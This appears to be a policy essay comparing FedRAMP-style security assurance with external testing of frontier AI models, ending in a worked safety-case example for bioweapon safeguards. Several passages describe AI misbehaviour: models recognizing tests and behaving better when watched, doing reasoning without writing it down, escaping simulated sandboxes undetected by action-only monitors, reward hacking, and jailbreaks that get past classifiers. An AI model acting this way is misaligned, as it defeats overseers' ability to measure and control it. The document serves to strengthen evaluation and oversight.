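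Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Earlier in 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version could not have caught it. Late testing also does not check a company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every place where it runs a model.

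In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

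OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments by four organizations. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR is examining misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire is analyzing the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares its role to contract work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

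OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the actual terms were much narrower. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

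FedRAMP has written rules for what its assessors must examine in every assessment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, so each evaluator has to negotiate access.

### What FedRAMP certifies when it certifies an AI product

A buyer could easily mistake an AI product's FedRAMP certificate for a form of frontier AI assurance. Will lists Perplexity, ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini for Government, which has a Class B pilot certificate. Perplexity's certificate lets two federal bodies use its search and question-answering service inside what the company calls its "certified environment."

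The certificate covers that environment and how well the provider protects the agency's data in it. Suppose the agency behind the grant portal uses a certified chatbot to summarize applications. The certificate is evidence that the provider guards applicants' bank details, but not about whether the chatbot leaves out a charity's main argument, invents a reason to reject the application or treats similar applicants differently.

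A new model could also change the summaries without changing how the provider stores data. The provider could then justify classifying the change as minor under FedRAMP's rules, even though it could matter more to the staff reading the summaries than any other change that year. The agency's authorizing official can still consider the model's behavior before signing an ATO for the portal, but will need evidence from another source.

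### Settings can be read, but behavior has to be sampled

A program can read the login rule for each of the portal's 400 accounts, but nobody can look up a comparable setting that shows whether a model will help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. Evaluators instead test the model on a sample of tasks and infer from the results how it will behave on the rest.

Even in the best case, testing can only put an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still produce up to 1,000 failures daily. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure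 when users keep inventing new requests.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. Running more of the same tests would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December study. Apollo Research counts "evaluation awareness," a model's ability to recognize a test, among the main reasons not to rely on tests of the finished model. If a newer model misbehaves less often in tests but also recognizes more of them, an evaluator can't tell from the scores whether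 its behavior has improved.

Evaluators have had a second source of evidence in the reasoning that many models write down as they work. Developers often have one AI model read another's reasoning and actions to flag problems. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

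One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier models had reached about six minutes. A model that can do this much work without writing it down could also do some of its planning that way. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

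In another experiment, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The result is a reason to distrust a monitor that sees only actions, but it doesn't measure how often models escape from real companies' systems.

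However, many of the controls around a model are ordinary software, which security teams already know how to test. A program can confirm that a sandbox blocks internet access, that only approved staff can copy the model, and that every run sends its records to the monitor. The last is the coverage check that would have found the portal's 20 missing contractor accounts. Security methods therefore transfer almost unchanged to these controls but need more adaptation for the model itself.

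### Tracing a claim to its evidence

A safety case could use identifiers to link its claims to their evidence, as OSCAL links the parts of a security plan. One claim Apollo Research is examining, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." The developer could link this claim to the records searched, the monitor that searched them and the model versions involved. If engineers later found that the monitor had skipped a week of records, a program could list every claim that relied on that monitor.

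This would require few resources and wouldn't need experts to agree on what makes a model safe. It would also expose weak points in an argument, because readers could immediately see any claim not linked to evidence.

Frontier AI has no agreed catalog of controls, so each developer currently writes its own claims. NIST's cybersecurity catalog is long and clumsy, but an assessor can use it to notice that a plan doesn't cover departing staff. Without a common list, a developer can leave out its most awkward risk and may still have good evidence for every claim it makes. A catalog is also hard to write while researchers disagree about which protections work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

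FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators (KSIs) may be a better model for now than the full catalog. Developers and evaluators could agree on a short list of outcomes, such as detecting every unauthorized attempt to copy a model, and let each company choose how to measure them. This approach would share a weakness of KSIs, which is that a company could choose a measure it was sure to pass.

Secrecy is a further obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. After a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of 4 December to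 supply the full report because the information could help other AI developers. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Agencies can read much of a cloud provider's evidence before they rely on it, but with frontier AI the public has to trust the evaluator. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A traceable safety case could do the same for every claim by marking each link to secret evidence. Readers still couldn't check that evidence, but they would know how much of the argument depended on it.

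### Expiry dates and rules for changes

The portal's approval became outdated mainly because developers released new code every week. A trained model doesn't change unless somebody trains it further or edits it, so a test result could in principle stay true of that version for years. That is an argument against giving AI evidence a fixed expiry date.

An evaluation result can lose its value even if the model stays the same. Users discover new ways around its safeguards, other companies' tools give it new abilities, and evaluators get better at drawing out skills that earlier tests missed. A finding in March that a model couldn't complete a cyberattack may have depended on the software available then. An expiry date requires someone to review the result even if nothing has set off an alarm, so that it doesn't remain in a safety case simply because nobody has objected to it.

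METR has already tried a calendar-based approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the AI agents that companies use internally have the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at each product release, which suits a company that improves its internal models for months between releases.

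Choosing the interval between checks is harder. FedRAMP can demand a check every three days because a program can read settings with little effort. METR's embedded assessment took specialists weeks, so it could not be repeated that often. But annual review is probably too slow. White's letter cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are probably getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that rate continues, a yearly assessment will cover about twice as much change as it used to. The interval could depend on the type of evidence, with daily checks on whether a monitor is receiving data and a new search for dangerous abilities every few months.

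The principle behind change rules, deciding in advance which changes invalidate which evidence, transfers well to frontier AI, but the detailed rules transfer badly. For a frontier model, the list of changes should include further training, a new tool, wider permissions, a new group of users, and a change to the monitor. If an evaluator tests a model that can only write text and the company later lets it run commands on the company's servers, an error that would once have misled a reader could delete a database, even though the model and its test scores have not changed.

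FedRAMP and the Army can sort many software changes by how much of a system they are likely to affect. A repair to the portal's photo upload probably won't affect its login page, and ordinary tests can confirm this. The effects of further training are much harder to predict, because training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. A developer therefore can't safely retest only the ability it meant to improve. The defense method of approving a release process is also risky, because the gates catch known faults and a new training run may produce behavior that no gate tests for.

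The rules would also have to apply before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards into those for research, internal use and outside use, and each stage gives a model more opportunities to do harm than the last. A company could treat each move to the next stage as a change that requires new evidence. The Hugging Face attack suggests that rules that applied only from the day of release would miss some of the most important changes.

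### Deadlines for failed checks

FedRAMP treats a failed check as a vulnerability with an owner and a deadline. Frontier developers could adopt this practice immediately for the software around their models. If an automated check finds that a group of internal agents has run without a monitor, engineers can connect the monitor or stop the agents the same day.

Fixing a flaw in the model's behavior, by contrast, may require retraining, which can take weeks, damage useful abilities and still fail. Training can also teach a model to avoid whatever triggered the alert without removing the underlying behavior. A four-day deadline for a full repair would encourage a company to make the model pass the test rather than fix the flaw.

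FedRAMP's deadlines are for lowering a flaw's rating, which a provider can do before it has a permanent repair. Similarly, an AI developer can remove a tool, limit a model to fewer users, block a type of request, require human approval for certain actions or return to an older model. It seems reasonable to set a deadline for these measures, plan retraining separately, and close the finding only after the model passes new tests that differ from those used in the training.

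Someone would also have to define failure. A login either requires a second factor or doesn't, but a model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, then never comply when the test is repeated. The developer therefore has to set an acceptable failure rate before the test and forbid rerunning a failed test until it passes. For the most severe harms, a single failure may justify a finding whatever the rate.

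The part of FedRAMP's rule that covers broken checks may be even more useful for AI. A test is a broken check if the model recognizes it as a test, and so is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning if the model no longer needs to write it. At present, a company might mention such problems in the limitations section of a system card. Logging them as findings would make someone responsible for fixing the check and would alert everyone whose claims depended on it.

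The legal deadlines in the EU code and SB 53 are mostly for reporting incidents to the authorities. They put pressure on companies to fix the cause but, unlike FedRAMP, don't set a schedule for fixing it.

Continuous checks on a frontier model can also be expensive. Constantin puts the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at "about 20% of compute overhead." Reading the portal's login settings each night costs almost nothing by comparison, so AI companies have a stronger financial reason to monitor only a sample.

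### Testing the tests

Outside evaluators have started to examine AI tests much as an independent assessor would examine the portal's nightly program. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating on a task to earn a high score). METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to do so again.

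Testing the checks themselves with planted faults is probably the security feature with the most to offer frontier AI assurance. A developer that doesn't fully trust its model also can't fully trust the tests it uses to judge the model, and the people who wrote those tests are the least likely to see what they left out. Monitors are also easy to test this way. An evaluator can insert the record of a simulated escape among thousands of ordinary records and see whether an alarm goes off and anyone responds.

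Tests of a model's motives are harder to check this way. An evaluator can train a copy of the model to have a known flaw and see whether the company's tests find it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose during training. A good result shows that the tests can detect flaws like the planted one.

Carroll recommends a form of outside testing that doesn't depend on a company's own checks. Once a military system meets its critical controls, teams of AI agents would attack it continuously, and officials would stop treating the remaining NIST controls as a checklist. AI developers could use such agents to search for failures in their models between human assessments. Carroll warns of automation bias and of the danger of collecting so much information about weaknesses in one place. An added problem for frontier AI is that the attacking agents may share the blind spots of the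 model they are testing, especially if the same company trained both.

Evaluator independence is at least as difficult for AI as for cloud services. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organizations. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on the findings. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticizes the group's separate independence standard. He writes that the standard covers current employment but not recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and that it can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to get invited back.

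The gaps Bak-Coleman lists are worth closing, but they don't prove his conclusion that the evaluations are "clearly captured" by the industry, and METR's November report on Anthropic was unwelcome enough to prompt calls for new regulation. A rule like FedRAMP's two-year wait between consulting and assessing would close the gap on past consulting, but FedRAMP hasn't solved the problem of repeat business either.

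The company's control over publication is a more immediate concern. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's rights to explain the limits of its own work, and describes them as essential. FedRAMP could learn from this, because its providers put the assessor's summaries into their own documents.

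### Borrowing another system's evidence

The grant portal inherits physical security from its cloud host, and the same arrangement works for companies that build on a frontier model. A firm that makes a medical chatbot from another company's model can reasonably rely on the developer's evidence about who can copy the model and how data is stored. They could also borrow OSCAL's method of pairing each protection with the customer's duties. For example, a content filter that works only when switched on would be paired with the customer's duty to leave it on.

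Evidence about a model's behavior transfers less well, because the chatbot firm adds instructions, medical records and tools that may change how the model acts. Even in security, according to Carroll, officials assess people, processes and technology together for a specific mission, and program managers often wrongly assume that an approval from elsewhere covers their own program. The firm would make the same mistake if it treated the model's system card as evidence about its own product, but it could use the card to decide what to test first.

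Developers also reuse evidence about one model to support claims about another. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report that applies a single argument to Claude Opus 4.6 and to any less capable Anthropic model. The argument is that if the stronger model can't automate research dangerously, a weaker one can't either. This works well for claims about what a model can't do, as long as the company measures the specific ability rather than relying on an overall ranking, because a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one task.

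Evidence about what one model is inclined to do doesn't carry over to another. A less capable model may be more willing to deceive its users than a stronger one that had better training. Evaluators also can't safely assume that a new model will behave as well as its predecessor, because the training that made it more capable may also have changed its behavior. An inherited protection in security is usually the same mechanism in the same system, whereas two models are separate systems even when they are similar.

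### Who could withdraw an approval

The defense department can suspend a system's continuous authorization and let the system keep running under its ordinary ATO. Similarly, a company could let a model it uses internally work on its own while monitoring is complete and no serious finding is overdue, and require human approval of each action when either condition fails. Engineers could keep working under this restriction, so managers would be more willing to impose it than to shut the model down.

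If approval is withdrawn, a developer can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Approval for that kind of release therefore needs stronger evidence at the start.

The larger difference is that FedRAMP has less leverage over frontier developers than over cloud providers. It can demand evidence from a cloud provider because a provider that loses its certificate loses federal customers. A frontier developer that sells to agencies has the same reason to protect its certificate, but the certificate currently depends on data security. If a company uses a model only for its own research, the model has no customers and FedRAMP has nothing to withhold, even though some of the most severe risks may arise during that internal use.

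A public agency could widen its demands by refusing to buy from any developer that doesn't let evaluators examine its internal models, just as a retailer can set conditions for a supplier's factory. Whether this works would depend on how much the developer needs the contract, and the leading companies now have many other customers.

Outside testing of frontier models still depends largely on the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. AISI's December results cover a prerelease version of a later Anthropic model, so the refusal wasn't permanent. Still, Anthropic faced mainly bad publicity for refusing, whereas a cloud provider that skipped its annual assessment would risk losing its certificate. The embedded evaluators can publish a critical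 report and, in some cases, reveal that the company withheld evidence, but the announced terms don't let them stop a training run.

Laws can cover models that a company uses internally but doesn't sell, which purchasing requirements can't. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule that the developer sets. The summaries give the state some information about these models. The law doesn't require the state to approve a model, so the state has no approval to revoke.

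Lawmakers and companies have proposed other arrangements, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) collects the American ones, from state bills to industry plans. Any law that gave an official the power to stop a model would also have to settle what evidence justifies using that power. In cybersecurity, an authorizing official can point to an unpatched server or an overdue repair. An official judging a frontier model might have to rely on a monitor with a known blind spot and a test that the model may have recognized as a test. The company might also dispute the interpretation of the results, and the official would have to decide before the evidence improved.

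## A worked example for one frontier AI safety claim

Suppose a developer has released a model called Heron 2 and claims that its safeguards stop it from giving serious help with biological weapons. The developer wants to keep this claim up to date. The record below takes its reasoning from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The developer, its staff, Heron 2 and all the numbers in the record are invented.

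### The claim and the requirement it answers

Anthropic first asks whether its model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to produce and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic effects. It calls this threshold CB-1 and says nobody can be fully confident whether a model has crossed it. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic therefore treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold and bases its case on the safeguards. It concludes that the remaining risk is "low, but still not negligible."

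The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers during a conversation and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers and pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. It also guards against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

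Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, to vetted users. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. A safeguards claim therefore has to name the classifier as well as the model. Heron's claim reads: "People with basic technical training cannot get sustained, serious help with a known biological weapon from Heron 2 running with classifier 7." The claim covers every service that runs the model, including those for staff and contractors. Separate records cover new kinds of weapon and theft of the weights.

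"Serious" also needs a definition. Anthropic's experts rate a model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Biology experts gave a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards a median of 2, so Heron's developer counts any answer rated 2 or higher as serious help.

The developer takes its requirement from a standard that Anthropic recommended to the whole industry in its February 2026 risk report. Under this standard, a company should make "a strong argument" that using its products or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is one company's wording, and a competitor could choose an easier standard.

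### The record

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Maximum age | Failure condition | Who acts, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the classifier reads every conversation | Test requests to every service; conversation counts from the model's servers compared with classifier logs | 1 day | A dangerous test request gets an answer, or more than 1 conversation in 10,000 has no log entry | On-call engineer, 4 hours |
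| Version: the model and classifier in use are the ones tested | Digital fingerprints of both | 1 day | Any mismatch | Release manager, 4 hours |
| Exemptions: only approved users bypass the classifier | Exempt accounts compared with signed approvals | 1 day | One account without an approval | Access manager, 1 hour |
| Blocking: the classifier stops dangerous requests | 1,200 test requests written by biosecurity experts | 90 days | It blocks less than 99% overall, or less than 95% on any topic | Classifier lead, 5 days |
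| Resistance: skilled attackers can't get sustained help | Automated attacks; attacks by human experts | 30 days; 180 days | One technique gets serious help on at least 4 of 8 test questions | Head of safeguards, 3 days |
| Threat: an attacker would need help over many weeks | Written review by outside specialists | 180 days | Reviewers find that one session could be enough | Chief safety officer, 14 days |

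Evidence older than its maximum age counts as a failure, even if the last result was good. The chief safety officer signs the approval and can restrict it without shutting the model down. Under the restriction, every biology question goes to an older, weaker model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in a similar state, with almost all biology requests going to a less capable model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

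The officer must suspend public access if someone is getting serious help and neither a repair nor the restriction has stopped it within three days. Access also ends if effective jailbreaks have been publicly known and unrepaired for more than nine days in any 90-day period. Anthropic's February report quotes an earlier forecast that such jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The developer based the nine-day limit on the stricter end of that range, one day in ten.

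### What a machine checks and what experts check

Programs handle the first three rows every day. For coverage, they send the same test requests to every service and confirm that each one blocks them. Anthropic tests Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service this way, with batches of identical prompts. For the version check, they calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. A matching fingerprint shows that the right file is in storage, but not that the service's answers come from it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights.

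The coverage check needs a count from the model's own servers because the classifier's logs can be missing when the classifier is off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. A search of the logs for errors would have found none, and test requests to the public services would all have passed.

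Anthropic later had a model read every message people had sent on those platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, Anthropic had published its February risk rating while the gap was still open and without considering those platforms. It has since corrected that rating from "very low" to "low."

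The last three rows need experts, although automated systems now do more of the attacking. Anthropic built an automated attack system and compared it with human bounty hunters on eight biology questions and three generations of classifier. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks to months. Heron's developer can therefore run automated attacks every month and after every change to the classifier.

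Experts still have to choose the questions, judge whether an answer would really help and look for methods the system wouldn't try. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes from the August report that AISI, the British institute, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. That was before Anthropic announced the automated system's results, and nobody has published a comparison of the system with AISI.

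The threat row depends most on judgment. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions and keep working. But it admits that it can't rule out a single session being enough. Mowshowitz argues that one session could be enough, because an attacker may be stuck on a single step and need only one good answer. If so, Heron's developer should treat a jailbreak that works on one question as a failure, and the limit of four is too lenient.

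Experts also need to retire evidence that no longer means much. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether its models can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order, because it doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory. An age limit on evidence would not catch this problem, since even a recent result can tell experts little about the risk.

### Which evidence each event cancels

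| Evidence | The developer retrains the classifier | The developer fine-tunes the model | An outsider reports a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Stays current | Needed for the new service | Stays current |
| Version | Needs a new fingerprint | Needs a new fingerprint | Stays current |
| Exemptions | Stays current | Needed for the new service | Stays current |
| Blocking | Expires | Doesn't carry over | Stays current |
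| Resistance | Expires | Doesn't carry over | Expires |
| Threat | Stays current | Doesn't carry over | Stays current unless the jailbreak contradicts it |

### A routine update to the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier because it was blocking too many harmless questions, such as requests to interpret lab results. The retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Before release, Anthropic checked that it would still generally block harmful requests and research questions that could serve good or bad ends.

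Heron's developer makes the same kind of change, replacing classifier 7 with classifier 8. The model stays the same, but the blocking and resistance results are for classifier 7 and can't be relied on for classifier 8. The release manager tells the classifier lead and the head of safeguards, who order new tests. Classifier 7 stays in service in the meantime, and the approval continues.

Classifier 7 had blocked 1,194 of the 1,200 test requests, or 99.5%. Classifier 8 blocks 1,188, which is exactly 99% and just meets the overall limit. However, nine of its 12 misses concern a single topic, where it blocks only 21 of 30 requests, or 70%, so it fails. The developer retrains it again, and the next version passes.

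The new version then goes through two days of automated attacks and a short bug bounty. Anthropic also generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. Once the results are in, the chief safety officer signs an approval that names the new classifier.

### A new fine-tuned version

Next, the developer trains Heron 2 further on medical records and laboratory methods to make Heron 2-Med, a version for hospitals. If an engineer tried to run it under Heron 2's approval, the daily version check would fail because the fingerprints differ.

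In its February report, Anthropic puts a derived model in the same safeguards class as the original. Heron's developer follows that rule, so Heron 2-Med must have the same strong safeguards, but the developer needs separate evidence that they work for the new model. It needs to repeat even the blocking test, although the classifier is unchanged, because the classifier also reads the model's answers, and the new model may word them differently.

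The outside specialists also have to review the threat row, because a model that is better at solving laboratory problems could supply some of the practical skill that an untrained attacker lacks. The experts rate Heron 2-Med's help with the safeguards off at a median of 3, up from 2 for Heron 2. An answer that gets past the classifier is now more useful to an attacker, so the developer sets the classifier to block more borderline questions, even though this will frustrate some doctors.

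Heron 2 keeps its approval throughout. Heron 2-Med has no approval until its tests are complete, but the chief safety officer could allow a 60-day trial for 200 hospital staff. The release manager tells the sales team and the hospital that the existing record doesn't cover the new model.

### A jailbreak while every automated check passes

On a Thursday, an outside researcher reports a way of phrasing requests that gets serious help on six of the eight test questions. All the daily checks had correctly passed that morning, since the classifier was running, the versions matched and the logs were complete. But the classifier had wrongly classified the researcher's requests as harmless.

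The blocking test, now 20 days old, is also still valid because none of its 1,200 requests used the new phrasing. The resistance evidence is only 12 days old, but it expires as soon as the head of safeguards confirms the report. The record now has five passes and one failure. A dashboard that averaged the rows would show 83%, so the approval has to depend on the worst row.

That evening, the head of safeguards tells the chief safety officer, the cloud companies that host Heron 2 and the developer's government contact. The officer restricts the approval, and biology questions start going to the older model. The safeguards team has until Sunday to block the technique. Its fix creates another new classifier, which needs new blocking and resistance tests before the officer can lift the restriction. The team also adds the technique to the test set.

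The response to a jailbreak depends on how serious it is, and Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Reviewers score how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on (its breadth), how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If the technique adds nothing to existing tools, they give it the lowest level without scoring the other factors. Otherwise they add up the scores to get a level, which they may raise but not lower. A version for biology would need its own definition of breadth, such as how many steps in making a weapon the technique helps with.

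Without an agreed scale, a limited finding can have drastic results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

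Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day interruption.

Anthropic also found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. That would probably put the jailbreak at the lowest level of Anthropic's draft severity scale. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the scale came out only after the event. Still, if the two sides had agreed in advance on a severity rating and a restricted form of approval, they would have had an alternative to shutting off the model for everyone.

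### How an outside assessor would test the record

An assessor could first compare the list of services in the coverage row with a list of every server that runs Heron 2. If a contractor platform appears only on the second list, the daily check has been missing it. The assessor could then have an engineer switch off the classifier for one harmless test account, as the internal setting did at Anthropic, and see whether the alarm goes off within a day.

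For the blocking row, the assessor picks the 99% figure, recalculates it from the raw results and checks which model and classifier produced them. This last check matters because developers often test more than one version. For example, the experts who rated Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier version without safeguards. That is a sensible way to measure what a model could do for an attacker, but it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

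The assessor should also test with new questions. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program get eight questions, and the company can train on their attempts. A classifier could become very good at handling those eight while improving less on the rest of biology. Specialists working for the assessor could write eight more, keep them secret and repeat the attacks with them.

To test the response, the assessor could send a real but minor jailbreak through the public reporting channel without warning the safeguards team. The time to confirmation is worth measuring because Anthropic said in February that fixes for jailbreaks found privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

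The assessor would also need to know who inside the company disagreed with the argument. For its review of a different part of the February report, METR received a nonpublic document that included Anthropic's internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In August, Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages and asked it to criticize the chapter on misaligned AI. The Next Web reports that the model found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over the risk rating. Heron's threat row has room for only one conclusion, so a reader would not learn of such a dispute.

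### Where the record could still mislead

A 99% blocking rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Getting 50 answers would take 5,000 attempts on average. That many blocked requests should be easy to notice, but no row in the record requires anyone to look for them, and an attacker could spread them over many accounts. In February, Anthropic said it had given less priority to reviewing conversations afterward because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

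Redactions could hide a missing row. Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from its models, but the public version redacts one of them, along with a section on safeguards. Developers have good reasons not to give attackers a guide, but if Heron's developer also redacts rows, it could at least publish how many.

The resistance row also depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, and it hires firms to look for jailbreaks sold privately online. By February those firms had found none that worked broadly. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't easily tell whether there were none or the firms failed to get into the places where people trade them. Heron's record would show a pass in both cases.
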